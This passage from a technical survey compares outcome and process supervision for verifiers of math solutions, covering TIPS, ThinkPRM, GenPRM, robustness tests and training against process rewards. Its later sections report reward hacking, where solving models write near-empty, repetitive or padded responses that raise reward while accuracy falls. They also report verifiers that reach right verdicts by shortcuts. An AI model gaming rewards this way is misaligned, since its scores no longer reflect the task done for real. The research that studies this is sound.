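These two terms link the steps to the outcome but do little to identify which step is at fault. In a three-step solution, S is 0.1 if either the first or the last step has $h = 0.9$ and the others have $h = 0$, or if all three steps have an h of about 0.54. The outcome loss is the same in each case, so only comparisons with other solutions could favour one of them.

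The method therefore adds a third term that uses the position z of the first error:

$$-\log\left[h_z \prod_{t<z}(1-h_t)\right].$$

The positions come from the step labels in the Math-Shepherd data, so this is not an outcome-only method. An experiment on MATH problems shows how much it relies on them. The first five rows vary the share of the available error positions used in training:

| Verifier | Best of 8 (%) | Best of 128 (%) |
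|---|---|---|
| Chained probabilities, no error positions | 47.0 | 38.2 |
| 10% of positions | 52.4 | 47.6 |
| 25% of positions | 54.0 | 52.0 |
| 50% of positions | 54.4 | 55.0 |
| All positions | 53.0 | 56.6 |
| Ordinary ORM | 51.6 | 49.2 |

Without positions, the chained model does worse than an ordinary ORM, and a larger sample makes it worse still. The reason is unclear, since an ORM's solution, which puts all the blame on the last step, would also fit the formula. Supplying a tenth of the positions recovers about half of the lost performance at 128 samples, which suggests that a few step labels help considerably once the formula links the steps.

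With all the positions, the method also guides a search well, reaching 64.1% in the comparison where the ORM reached 60.7% and the implicit PRM 52.6%. This is good evidence for combining outcome and step labels, but not for getting step scores from outcomes alone.

### Separate outputs for correctness and value

The chained model uses one number for two quantities, because it treats a wrong step as one from which the solution cannot recover. *Better Process Supervision with Bi-directional Rewarding Signals* keeps them apart. Its verifier, BiRM, has one output for whether each step is correct and another for the value of the prefix. To rank partial solutions, it combines them as

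$$f_t = g_t + \beta\,v_t,$$

where $g_t$ is an aggregate of the correctness scores so far, $v_t$ is the predicted value and β is a weight. The idea comes from A*, a search algorithm that adds the cost of the path so far to an estimate of the remaining cost.

The correctness labels come from the language model DeepSeek-V3, which judged each step. The value labels can be Monte Carlo estimates or simply the outcome label copied to every step. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen base model, the results on 500 MATH problems were:

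| Verifier | Best of 128 (%) | Best of 512 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ORM | 59.6 | 59.4 |
| PRM, correctness only | 60.3 | 58.4 |
| BiRM, value from outcome labels | 61.8 | 61.1 |
| BiRM, value from soft Monte Carlo labels | 62.4 | 63.4 |

The copied outcome labels thus add something to a model that already has step labels, though less than Monte Carlo estimates do.

Before building BiRM, the team compared a correctness model with a value model on PRMBench. The correctness model found more of the errors early in a solution, and the value model found more of the later ones. One likely reason is that an early mistake can still be repaired, so it may lower the value only slightly, while a late mistake usually settles the outcome. If that is right, a verifier that has learned value from outcomes will be weakest at finding early errors, which are the ones ProcessBench tests, since its task is to find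 the first error in a solution. BiRM did better than either model at every stage.

Whether the ordinary ORM or PRM guided search better depended on the problems. With 100 samples on GSM8K, the 7-billion-parameter model reached 91.2% with the ORM and 88.4% with the PRM, and the ORM also did better with the other two base models. On the MATH problems, the PRM did slightly better with all three models. Outcome labels may be enough to guide search on school word problems, where a wrong step usually means a wrong answer.

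### Theorems about outcome supervision

In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) use reinforcement-learning theory to compare two datasets of solutions with H steps each, one with a reward recorded for every step and one with only the total. They fit a step-reward function $\hat r$ to the totals by least squares, so that the fitted rewards for each solution add up to roughly its recorded total.

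However, a model trained on these rewards will write different solutions from those in the data. How much this matters depends on coverage, which can be measured in two ways. Trajectory coverage is how much likelier the new model is to produce any given complete solution than the model that wrote the data. State-action coverage is the same comparison for a single step from a given state. For example, suppose a maze has 20 junctions, and turning left or right at each one leads to the same next junction. If the data come from random turns and the new model always goes left, each left turn is twice as likely as before, but the complete route is 2²⁰, or about a million, times likelier.

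Researchers had assumed that learning from totals requires trajectory coverage. Jia and colleagues prove that state-action coverage is enough. With high probability,

$$\left|J_{\hat r}(\pi)-J(\pi)\right| \lesssim H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C_{\text{sa}}\,\log(|\mathcal R|/\delta)}{n}},$$

where J(π) is the true expected total reward of the new model π, $J_{\hat r}(\pi)$ is the same quantity under the fitted rewards, $C_{\text{sa}}$ measures state-action coverage, $|\mathcal R|$ is the number of candidate reward functions, δ is the allowed chance of failure and n is the number of solutions. The error grows only polynomially with H, so in this sense outcome supervision is statistically no harder than process supervision.

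The theorem is less useful for written reasoning than for the maze. If the state is the whole text so far, different openings never lead to the same state. The last state and step together contain the complete solution, so the two kinds of coverage are equal and may both be very large. The theorem would help more if a short summary of the text could serve as the state, so that many openings led to the same state.

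The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the fitted rewards are right at each step, because it only bounds the error in the expected total. For example, a reward function could give 0 to every line except the last, which gets 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. Its totals are exactly right for every model, so the error that the theorem bounds is zero, but it locates no mistakes. This is an ideal ORM written in the form of a PRM, much like the one that the weakest-link team got by accident.

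Jia and colleagues also prove that the advantage function of any model can serve as an optimal process reward, while rewarding the value itself can lead to worse results. The advantage function measures how much a step changes the value, with the model that continues the solution held fixed. For example, a step that takes the value from 0.85 to 0.10 has an advantage of −0.75.

Suppose, for example, that the value before the first step is 0.5, and that a wrong solution then has values of 0.9, 0.9 and 0 while a right one has 0.3, 0.4 and 1. Adding up the values gives 1.8 and 1.7, so the wrong solution scores higher. Adding up the advantages gives −0.5 and +0.5, because the intermediate values cancel and leave only the outcome minus the starting value.

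This cancellation supports using changes in value as training rewards, as the implicit PRM does. But the theorem is about the true advantage function, and advantages computed from an ORM are differences between estimated prefix values. Even the true advantages may not identify wrong steps, since a wrong step that the continuing model always repairs has an advantage of zero.

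## Written-out checking trained only on outcomes

Fan and colleagues trained two discriminative verifiers, the implicit PRM and AutoPSV, on final-answer labels. Both score steps without writing anything first, and their F1 on ProcessBench stayed below 46. The team's own method, TIPS (Thinking-Induced Process Supervision), also learns only from final-answer labels, but its verifier writes out a check before judging. TIPS raised one 4-billion-parameter model's F1 from 60.3 to 85.2. The same model's accuracy at choosing among eight answers, a task closer to its training labels, rose by only half a point.

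### One reward for the whole response

The verifier reads a problem and a solution split into numbered paragraphs. It writes out its reasoning, then labels each paragraph 1 or 0, and then the answer 1 or 0. Under its prompt, it must mark a paragraph wrong if it relies on an earlier wrong one, so the step labels approximate prefix correctness. The last label concerns only the answer, so when two sign errors cancel in the algebra problem, the verifier can mark the steps wrong and the answer right, which an ORM with a single score can't do.

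Reinforcement learning then rewards only the last label, with 1 if it matches the truth and 0 if it doesn't. The algorithm, a version of GRPO (group relative policy optimization), samples several responses to the same input and subtracts their average reward from the reward of each. Every token in a response gets that difference as credit, including tokens in the step labels, which nobody grades. Suppose the verifier checks one solution eight times and reaches the right verdict six times. The average reward is 0.75, so every token in those six responses gets +0.25 and every token in the other two gets −0.75.

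Much of this credit is undeserved, because a response that marks line 2 as wrong when the mistake is in line 5 still gets +0.25 throughout, as long as it rejects the wrong answer. The step labels can still improve if careful checks lead to the right verdict more often than careless ones. Suppose careful checks reach the right verdict 90% of the time and careless ones 60%, and the verifier writes both equally often. Careful checks then get an average credit of +0.15, and careless ones get −0.15. If both kinds are right equally often, training does not favor either.

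### Large gains on steps, small gains on answers

Fan and colleagues trained each verifier in one pass through 3,200 solutions to MATH problems. The "thinking" model in the table is a version of Qwen3 that writes long reasoning before it responds. The best-of-8 column shows the average over five benchmarks, for which a general-purpose 7-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote the solutions.

| Verifier | Labels used to train it as a verifier | ProcessBench F1 | Best-of-8 (%) |
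|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct, prompted | none | 63.8 | 71.6 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct with TIPS | final answers | 77.7 | 72.8 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking, prompted | none | 60.3 | 72.8 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking with TIPS | final answers | 85.2 | 73.3 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct as a discriminative PRM | cleaned Monte Carlo | 61.7 | 69.2 |
| Qwen's released 72B PRM | Monte Carlo and judge agree | 78.3 | – |
| GPT-5.4-Instruct, prompted | none | 79.4 | – |
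| o1-mini, prompted | none | 87.9 | – |

The thinking model with TIPS has a higher F1 than every trained PRM in the comparison, including one 18 times its size. OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, still does better with only a prompt.

Best-of-8 left less room for improvement, with majority voting at 67.8% and a ceiling of 78.1%, but that doesn't fully explain the difference. Training closed over 60% of the thinking model's distance to a perfect F1, but only about a tenth of its distance to the best-of-8 ceiling. Four extra right answers on Minerva Math account for more than half of the best-of-8 gain.

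A likelier reason is that the model can choose an answer without finding an error. Even before TIPS, the thinking model solved 80% of the 2026 AIME problems. It can probably solve most of the best-of-8 problems itself and pick a solution that matches its own answer. That choice gives little information about where the other solutions went wrong. One could test this by showing the verifier only the eight final answers. If it chose nearly as well, best-of-8 would mostly measure its ability to solve the problems.

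During training, the Instruct model became 17.6 points more accurate at judging solutions one at a time, the role it was trained for, but its best-of-8 result rose by only 1.2 points. A verifier that is too lenient with every solution can become stricter, and so more accurate, without changing how it ranks them. Best-of-8 depends on that ranking, so it hardly measures this kind of improvement.

Some of the F1 gain may also have little to do with better checking. Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reward Models That Think*, found that reasoning models prompted as verifiers often gave no usable verdict. Some repeated themselves until they ran out of tokens, and others solved the problem from scratch instead of checking the solution. Before training, the thinking model scored 52.1 on ProcessBench's GSM8K problems, compared with 64.8 for the Instruct model, even though the thinking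 model is much better at solving problems. If it often failed to give labels in the required format, part of its 37-point gain on these problems came from learning that format.

Better problem-solving does not explain this result, at least for the Instruct model. TIPS left the model's AIME accuracy at 53.3% and lowered its accuracy on another competition, HMMT, from 36.4% to 31.8%. Fan and colleagues also trained the same model to solve problems, again rewarding only right answers. This raised its AIME accuracy to 55.8% but slightly lowered its ProcessBench F1, from 63.8 to 62.8.

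### What the written check has to contain

Fan and colleagues explain the transfer from outcomes to steps with a bound from information theory, which measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has 1 bit of uncertainty and a certain event has 0. Let R be the model's internal representation of the problem and solution before it writes anything, Z the written check, Y the true step labels and D the true outcome. If the verdict is wrong with probability $P_e$, then

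$$I(Z;Y\mid R)\;\ge\;H(D\mid R)-H_b(P_e)-H(D\mid Y,R).$$

The left side is the information about the steps that the check adds to R. On the right, $H(D\mid R)$ is the uncertainty about the outcome before the check. The uncertainty about the outcome after the check is at most $H_b(P_e)$, the uncertainty of an event with probability $P_e$. The last term is the uncertainty that would remain if every step label were known.

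Suppose the outcome starts with 0.90 bits of uncertainty, as when the verifier gives every solution a 68% chance of being right. Verdicts that are wrong 5% of the time leave at most 0.29 bits, so the check supplied at least 0.61 bits about the outcome. If knowing all the step labels would still leave 0.20 bits of uncertainty about the outcome, at most 0.20 of those 0.61 bits can be unrelated to the steps. The check therefore contains at least 0.41 bits about the steps.

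This bound guarantees at most 1 bit of information because the outcome is a single yes-or-no label, whereas identifying the first error among ten equally likely steps takes about 3.3 bits. A check that consisted only of "the numerator should be 14, so this solution is wrong" could satisfy the bound, even though it would show only that some step is wrong and not which one.

Even if the check identifies the error, the verifier still has to write the correct step labels, and the reward does not depend on them. Two annotators with doctoral-level expertise examined the trained Instruct model's responses to 60 ProcessBench solutions. The model located the first error correctly in 47 cases but explained it incorrectly in nine of those.

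ProcessBench's labels give a rough idea of the last term. In its Omni-MATH portion, 759 solutions contain a wrong step, and 259 of them still reach the right answer. Knowing whether a solution contains a wrong step therefore leaves about 0.70 bits of uncertainty about its outcome. The table repeats this calculation for each source of problems and gives the F1 gains from TIPS.

| Source of problems | Uncertainty left about the outcome (bits) | F1 gain, Instruct | F1 gain, thinking |
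|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.11 | 19.8 | 37.4 |
| MATH | 0.37 | 13.9 | 17.6 |
| OlympiadBench | 0.53 | 10.9 | 24.0 |
| Omni-MATH | 0.70 | 10.9 | 20.6 |

Both models gain most on GSM8K, where the steps nearly determine the outcome, but the thinking model's gains on the other datasets don't follow the pattern. On Omni-MATH, even if the initial uncertainty were 1 bit and only 5% of verdicts were wrong, these figures would guarantee only 0.01 bits of information about the steps. Yet the two models' F1 scores rose by 10.9 and 20.6 points. The models trained only on MATH problems, where steps and outcomes are more closely linked, and presumably applied what they learned there to harder problems.

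### When the steps stop improving

TIPS hardly works without the written check. When Fan and colleagues had the Instruct model output its labels directly, its initial F1 fell to 47.5. Training then added 0.7 points, compared with 13.9 for the version that writes a check. The direct-label version's verdicts became 5.6 points less accurate, so the error term in the bound stayed large.

The cause may be a lack of variety in the responses. The entropy of the model's output, a measure of how much it varies, was 0.002 without the check and 0.31 with it. Without the check, eight attempts to label the same solution would nearly always give the same labels and earn the same reward, so subtracting the average reward would leave the model nothing to learn from. The experiment is good evidence that this training method needs written reasoning, but other methods might still teach a verifier to label steps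 directly.

The older Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's verdicts improved quickly, but its F1 on ProcessBench peaked early and then fell. A version that had learned from DeepSeek's R1 improved on both measures and then levelled off. Fan and colleagues suspect that the weaker model found a shortcut for predicting the outcome without judging the steps properly.

In the bound, a shortcut lowers $H(D\mid R)$. Training changes R as well as the written check, so a model can learn to predict the outcome before it writes anything. The check then no longer has to contain much about the steps. Fan and colleagues recommend stopping training when verdict accuracy levels off and responses start to shorten. This rule requires no step labels. But they did not measure $H(D\mid R)$, and the model may have been too weak to express its judgements as sound reasoning.

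*RL Tango* (2025) used nearly the same reward for its verifier over a year earlier and had an extreme version of this problem. It trained the verifier alongside a solving model, and because most early solutions were wrong, the verifier learned to reject everything. If 95% of solutions are wrong, the outcome has only 0.29 bits of uncertainty, and a verifier that always answers "wrong" errs just 5% of the time, so the bound guarantees nothing. Giving more weight to the rarer correct solutions kept the verifier from learning to reject everything.

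The *RL Tango* verifier, built on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, reached an F1 of 43.9 on ProcessBench, compared with 32.6 for the prompted Instruct version of that model. *RL Tango* also tracked the verifier's step labels during training on a toy task, joining the last letters of several words, in which a program can check every step. The verifier's step and outcome scores rose together, but they soon levelled off if the solving model stayed fixed. New kinds of solutions may make it harder for the verifier to rely on a shortcut, though TIPS did well with a fixed set of solutions.

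Steps and outcomes are less closely linked in tasks for tool-using agents. AgentProcessBench measures how often a verifier finds the first error in such an agent's work. TIPS raised average accuracy from 42.5% to 45.0% for the Instruct model, from 43.7% to 49.1% for the thinking model, and from 41.5% to 46.0% for a larger Qwen3 model. The larger model gained 17.2 points on GAIA, a set of tasks for general assistants, but lost 3.2 points on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several sources.

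Fan and colleagues attribute the smaller gains to the last term of the bound. An agent can fail because it never took a needed action or gathered too little evidence, even if no single step was clearly wrong. It can also do everything correctly and be stopped by a login wall. The step labels therefore leave much of the outcome undetermined. Consistent with this, improvements in verdict accuracy led to smaller improvements on steps for agents than for mathematics.

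### Written checks trained on step labels

Khalifa and colleagues trained their verifier, ThinkPRM, with human step labels. They had a larger reasoning model check solutions from PRM800K and kept 1,000 checks whose verdicts matched the human label on every step. This took about 8,000 labels. They compared the 14-billion-parameter version with a discriminative PRM built on the same base model and trained on all 712,000 labels. ThinkPRM scored up to 8 F1 points higher on ProcessBench and was at least as good at picking answers to MATH problems. It also scored 8 points higher on 86 physics questions and 4.5 points higher on programming problems, although it was trained only on mathematics.

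Writing out the check improved both roles, but another experiment by Khalifa and colleagues seems to contradict TIPS. They also selected checks by outcome alone, keeping those whose verdict on the last step matched whether the final answer was right. This left 128,000 checks, about twice as many as their filter on step labels. Yet a 1.5-billion-parameter verifier trained on this larger set was much worse at guiding a search than one trained on the checks filtered by step labels.

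Filtering by outcome keeps checks that reach the right verdict by luck, and the verifier then learns to imitate them. TIPS rewards lucky checks too, but it also penalizes checks that lead to wrong verdicts and keeps sampling new checks from the model as it trains. TIPS also started from stronger models, and the two teams tested different uses. Nobody has compared the methods on the same base model and data, so it is unclear which difference matters most.

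Step labels are not always the better filter. In the comparison across fourteen domains, where a language model supplied the step labels, the generative PRM did worse than the generative ORM. ThinkPRM had the advantages of human labels and of being tested mostly on mathematics.

In *GenPRM*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a verifier that checks each step in words, writes a short program to test it and reads the program's output. In training, a step counts as correct if the value after it is at least 80% of the value before it. For example, a step that lowers the value from 0.5 to 0.3 counts as wrong, though a hard Monte Carlo label would probably mark it correct. They also discarded any solution on which a language-model judge disagreed with these labels.

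Without written checks, the 7-billion-parameter version scored 60.0 on ProcessBench. It scored 75.2 with one written check per step and 80.5 with the average of eight. Most of the improvement therefore comes from writing a check, and about five points come from averaging several. Zhao and colleagues also found that it outperformed the other PRMs they tested at picking answers on four mathematics benchmarks, and that averaging more checks increased its lead.

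Like the TIPS results, these results show that written checking greatly improves step scores. They show clearer gains in answer selection, but their main comparisons are with discriminative PRMs, while TIPS's half-point gain is over the same model already writing out its checks. The TIPS models lead the discriminative PRM in the first table by about 4 points.

### Proofs without a final answer

A proof has no final answer to compare with a reference, so its outcome label depends on whether the whole argument is sound. Under strict grading, the step labels determine the outcome, so the last term of the bound is zero. Training on verdicts should therefore work especially well for proofs, provided the verifier can't predict the verdicts without checking the steps.

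That condition is hard to meet. In *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*, Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues (2025) tested a crude rule on a public set of graded proofs. The rule rejected every proof for a problem containing the word "triangle", and accepted any other proof only if it contained a row of three dashes. It was right 65% of the time, compared with 61% for GPT-4.1. Language models often got geometry wrong, and the stronger models in the set tended to divide their proofs with dashes.

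Mahdavi and colleagues then trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on this collection, rewarding only correct verdicts on whole proofs. On a separate set of competition proofs, its F1 (the usual measure combining precision and recall) for recognizing correct proofs rose from 37.2 to 68.8 with one prompt but fell from 69.3 to 65.4 with another. Training mostly raised the weaker prompt's score to the level of the stronger prompt's.

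Mahdavi and colleagues also tested the verifier on solutions to problems with known answers, half of them right and half wrong. With the first prompt, 60.4% of the solutions it accepted before training had the right answer, compared with 62.6% afterwards, which is within the normal variation between runs. But the share of right answers it accepted fell from 67% to 17%. These figures imply that the share of wrong answers it accepted also fell, from about 44% to about 10%. The verifier had become much stricter without getting noticeably better at telling right from wrong. They suggest that it had learned to spot missing justifications and set a better threshold, more than to judge the mathematics.

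Judging proofs step by step did not help either. When a model judged each step separately and accepted a proof only if every step passed, it wrongly accepted fewer proofs. But false alarms again accumulated across steps, and the model rejected so many sound proofs that overall accuracy fell.

*Hard2Verify* tests verifiers on whole solutions and single steps, mostly in proofs. The table shows the same kind of F1 as ProcessBench for three tasks: judging whole solutions, naming the first wrong step directly, and finding that step by labelling every step in turn.

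| Verifier | Whole solution | First error, named directly | First error, from step labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 89.5 | 69.7 | 75.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 83.7 | 60.6 | 64.8 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 83.3 | 45.3 | 57.8 |
| o3 | 82.6 | 57.3 | 60.6 |

The two gpt-oss models judge whole solutions almost equally well, but the larger one is clearly better at finding the first error. This can happen because a verifier can correctly reject a proof after flagging the wrong line. Labelling every step, as TIPS requires, narrows the gap in finding the first error from 15 points to 7.

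Newer training methods also grade what comes before the verdict. *LeanPRM* (2026) uses proofs paired with versions in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and rewards correct step labels as well as the verdict. In one example, steps 5 and 6 of a proof are wrong. A verifier that flags only step 6 and rejects the proof gets a reward of 0.65, whereas TIPS would give it the full reward of 1. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) adds "meta-verification", a check of the verifier's own criticism, and reports that this made the verifier invent far fewer errors.

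## What the scores depend on: altered inputs, stated reasons and training pressure

A verifier may do well on a benchmark because it has learned to judge whether steps are valid or to estimate value, or because it responds mostly to surface consistency. Surface consistency means that the numbers carry over from line to line, the wording resembles that of correct solutions, and the ending fits the rest. Ordinary solutions rarely show which explanation is right, because a sound solution usually does well on all three criteria. Researchers have therefore altered verifiers' inputs, compared verifiers' stated reasons with people's, and trained solving models to get higher scores from verifiers.

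### New steps before the same answer

Lee and colleagues tested whether ORMs could be scoring solutions to well-known problems just by comparing the final answer with a memorized one. They took the ProcessBench solutions that reach the right answer despite a wrong step, kept the final step of each and replaced all the earlier ones with steps from other solutions. This change would not affect the scores of an ORM that used only the final answer, but F1 at identifying right answers fell markedly for both discriminative and generative ORMs. The drop was larger for the 7-billion-parameter versions than for the 1.5-billion-parameter ones.

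This rules out pure memorization of answers, but the ORMs may not have checked whether any step was valid. If the algebra solution ended in "x = 14" after five lines about the price of bread, a verifier could reject it without doing any algebra. The ORMs had also accepted the original solutions more readily than the PRMs did, even though each contained a wrong step. Larger models may just be better at noticing when the steps do not fit the answer. A stricter test would keep every step on the same problem and change one line to introduce a subtle mistake.

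### Deleting or changing the problem

Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, had verifiers choose among solutions after deleting the problem, pairing each solution with a different problem, or deleting half of the steps. The table shows average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote the solutions for the Skywork PRM, and a much weaker 1-billion-parameter Llama model wrote those for the two RLHFlow verifiers.

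| What the verifier received | Skywork 1.5B PRM, best of 16 | RLHFlow 8B ORM, best of 8 | RLHFlow 8B PRM, best of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem and full solution | 66.5 | 35.2 | 33.0 |
| Solution without the problem | 66.1 | 32.2 | 31.1 |
| Problem and second half of the steps | 65.5 | 32.2 | 30.8 |
| Problem and first half of the steps | 64.6 | 32.6 | 29.7 |
| Solution with a different problem | 65.4 | 24.0 | 23.2 |
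| No verifier, one answer | 64.4 | 24.8 | 24.8 |

With the problem deleted from its input, the Skywork PRM did only 0.4 points worse. Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models' scores depend more on whether a solution is coherent than on whether it solves the problem. They also call the effect on the RLHFlow verifiers minor, but the ORM's 10.4-point gain over a single answer shrank by 3 points, and the PRM's 8.2-point gain shrank by 1.9.

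One would also expect a small loss from a verifier that checks steps, because solutions tend to restate the problem. Lines 2 and 3 of the algebra solution contain both of the problem's conditions, so someone who had never seen the problem could still check lines 4 to 6. They could not catch a misreading of the problem, such as "3x + 7" for the denominator.

When Xu and colleagues swapped in a different problem, using the two RLHFlow verifiers worked no better than taking a single answer. They also replaced the numbers in the problem with random ones and left the solution unchanged. On GSM8K, this changed the Skywork PRM's scores more than deleting or swapping the problem did. They interpret this as sensitivity to consistency, but a good step checker should react the same way, since the solution's numbers no longer match the problem's.

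Given only the first half of the steps, the RLHFlow ORM still picked better solutions than the PRM (32.6% versus 29.7%). An ORM's scores for unfinished solutions can evidently be useful for comparing solutions to the same problem, even if they are poor at locating errors.

### An assumption that nobody uses

Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, made similar changes to ProcessBench solutions, along with some that leave the mathematics intact. They scored each solution with two 7B PRMs, using the lowest step score from Qwen's released model and the last step score from a Skywork model. The table gives the average change in score on a scale from 0 to 1.

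| Change | Qwen PRM | Skywork PRM |
|---|---|---|
| Steps reworded | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Statements reordered within a step | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| Problem deleted | −0.07 | −0.20 |
| Numbers in the problem changed | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Unfounded assumption added to a step | −0.78 | −0.15 |

Of the alterations, an added assumption best distinguishes a score that measures step validity from one that estimates value. In one example, the sentence "Assuming that a and b are both greater than 20" is added to a solution about remainders. Nothing in the problem supports the assumption, so a step-validity score should fall. But if the later lines never use it, the answer is unaffected and a value estimate should hardly change. The Qwen PRM's score fell by 0.78 on average and the Skywork PRM's by only 0.15.

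This matches what the two models are supposed to estimate. Qwen's training labels required a judge to agree on the position of the first error, whereas Tiwari and colleagues describe Skywork's scores as estimates of the chance of success. But the aggregation rules could produce the same pattern, since a solution's score can recover after one bad step only under the rule that takes the last step's score. Scoring both PRMs with both rules would show how much of the difference comes from the models.

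The Qwen PRM's average also combines many altered solutions whose scores fell by almost 1 with many whose scores barely changed. The PRM therefore catches some unfounded assumptions and misses others completely.

Changing the numbers leaves the solution as fluent as before but lowers the Qwen PRM's score by 0.85, which is hard to reconcile with Tiwari and colleagues' conclusion that PRMs work as "fluency detectors". Their results for swapped problems are unclear because the text describes Skywork as stricter than Qwen, but the summary statistics show a larger average fall in score for Qwen.

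### Right verdicts for other reasons

Generative verifiers write out their reasons, so researchers can compare those reasons with people's. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a Qwen team made this comparison for models that judge which of two responses is better. They took examples from HelpSteer3, a set of expert preferences covering general conversation, code, science and several languages. GPT-5 split each expert's explanation into separate points, and the team kept examples with three to seven points.

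The model under test lists a fixed number of reasons, such as five, before its verdict. Another language model then pairs them with the human points. Each reason can match at most one point, so a vague reason cannot earn credit several times. If $S_k$ is the total match score for example k and $|H_k|$ is the number of human points, then

$$\text{rationale consistency} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\frac{S_k}{|H_k|}.$$

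A model that recovers three of four human points in every example would score 0.75.

The best of 19 models scored only about 0.4. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini chose the preferred response about equally often, but o3-mini's rationale consistency was almost 50% lower. In one example, a user asks for advertisements of at most 100 characters, and both models choose the right response. The larger model's rationale is that the rejected response exceeds the limit and omits the product's name. The smaller model's rationale cites the chosen response's emojis and its label "Under 100 Characters", without checking the length.

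Wang and colleagues call this "deceptive alignment", a term that usually refers to a model that behaves well in training while pursuing other goals. These results don't require such goals, since a model that relies on shortcuts would behave the same way. The 0.4 is also hard to interpret without knowing how many of one expert's reasons another would also give. A model limited to five reasons cannot score above 5/7 on an example with seven human points.

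The training experiment avoids these problems because it compares versions of the same model. One version earned a reward only for the right verdict. For the other, the reward for a right verdict also depended on how many human points its reasons matched and how high in the list they appeared.

| Training | Rationale consistency, HelpSteer3 | Rationale consistency, creative writing |
|---|---|---|
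| None | 0.251 | 0.239 |
| Right verdicts only | 0.211 | 0.168 |
| Right verdicts and human-like reasons | 0.372 | 0.253 |

During training, the two versions gave the right verdict about equally often, but the version rewarded only for verdicts began to give worse reasons. The share of its reasons that praised one response without comparing it with the other rose from about 18% to 62%. On two other benchmarks of preference and correctness judgements, rewarding human-like reasons raised average accuracy from 76.8% to 82.9% for a 14-billion-parameter model and from 80.3% to 84.6% for a 30-billion-parameter one.

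Outcome rewards had the opposite effect in TIPS, where they greatly improved step labels. The tasks probably explain much of the difference. Length and tone can predict which chat response people prefer, so a verifier can often reach the right verdict without checking anything. In mathematics, careful checking is more likely to help. The human points also describe the merits of whole responses, so the preference results are weak evidence of whether a mathematics verifier can find a wrong line.

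### Training against a process reward

Altered inputs test a verifier only on changes that a researcher thought of. Training a solving model reinforces whatever raises its reward, so it can expose weaknesses in the verifier that nobody anticipated. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* compares two PRMs built on the same 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and the same PRM800K solutions, one with human step labels and one with no labels of any kind.

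For the unsupervised PRM, a language model reads solutions with a plus or minus sign after each step. The probabilities it gives these signs measure how plausible a proposed first-error position is. The PRM learns to choose positions that score well across a batch of about 13 solutions. The method uses no human labels or reference answers.

The team then used each PRM as the only reward for three solving models, with three runs per combination:

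| Solving model | PRM trained on human labels | Unsupervised PRM |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | collapsed within 50 iterations | completed all 532 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | collapsed after several hundred | completed all 532 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | collapsed at about 30 | failed at about 100 |

In the completed runs, training with the unsupervised PRM also produced better solvers than training with a final-answer check. For the larger mathematics model, average accuracy on three benchmarks was 54.3% with the PRM and 52.6% with the answer check. For the smaller model, it was 47.3% and 43.2%, respectively.

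Training failed in different ways with the two PRMs. With the PRM that used human labels, the solving models ended up writing almost nothing, and the PRM still gave these near-empty responses fairly high scores. With the unsupervised PRM, the general-purpose model wrote a correct opening step and stopped.

To find the cause, the team used the unsupervised PRM to label the PRM800K steps, then trained a third PRM on those labels with the ordinary supervised method. The solving model stopped giving near-empty responses but still exploited the reward, now by putting its whole solution into a single step. The kind of failure therefore seems to come from the labels rather than the training method, though the team tested only one solving model. Why the human labels leave a PRM more open to exploitation remains unknown.

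### Rewards that rise while accuracy does not

These runs used a method from *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025). Reinforcement learning normally credits a step with the sum of the rewards that follow it. When a PRM supplies those rewards, a model can raise its total by writing more of the kinds of steps that score well. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, the model learned to write preliminary thoughts without solving the problem, and the run collapsed by training step 25. Their method instead credits each step with the lowest reward that follows it, so extra high-scoring steps add nothing.

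This helped considerably. With the PRM as the only reward, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model averaged 49.3% on five benchmarks, compared with 48.3% when trained on answer checks, and it needed about 30% as many training steps. But the 49.3% figure comes from the best version saved during training. At step 270, the PRM's reward rose while the share of correct answers fell sharply, and this eventually happened in every run that relied on the PRM alone.

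Adding answer checks for a tenth of the problems kept training stable and raised the average to 53.3%. Nearly all of that gain comes from one benchmark, AMC 2023. On the other four, the average is 46.0% with the answer checks and 45.4% without them. Adding answer checks is also not a reliable remedy, since the PRM with human labels in the unsupervised study failed even with the same share of them.

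Cheng and colleagues attribute the late collapse to the PRM scoring each step from only the text so far, with no information about whether more steps will follow. The PRM therefore receives the same text whether a correct but empty remark begins a solution, where it is harmless, or is the whole solution, where it is worthless. They suggest that generative PRMs might avoid this problem. But *ScalePRM* (2025) describes a solving model that maximized generative process rewards by adding irrelevant material, while its accuracy on MATH and AIME problems fell to nearly zero. Preventing this required strict rules about response format.

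Tiwari and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on AIME problems, using two other PRMs to supply the reward. With a small Skywork PRM, the reward rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 4%. With Qwen's 7B PRM, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 steps and accuracy fell to zero, because the model wrote the same harmless introductory sentence for every problem. The problems are far too hard for such a small model, so accuracy had little chance to rise, but the experiment still shows how high the reward can go even so.

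They also reworded the solutions that the model had learned to write for the Skywork PRM. On a later year's AIME problems, the average score was 0.246 before training, 0.641 after it and 0.472 once the trained model's solutions had been reworded. Wording therefore accounts for

$$\frac{0.641-0.472}{0.641-0.246}\approx 43\%$$

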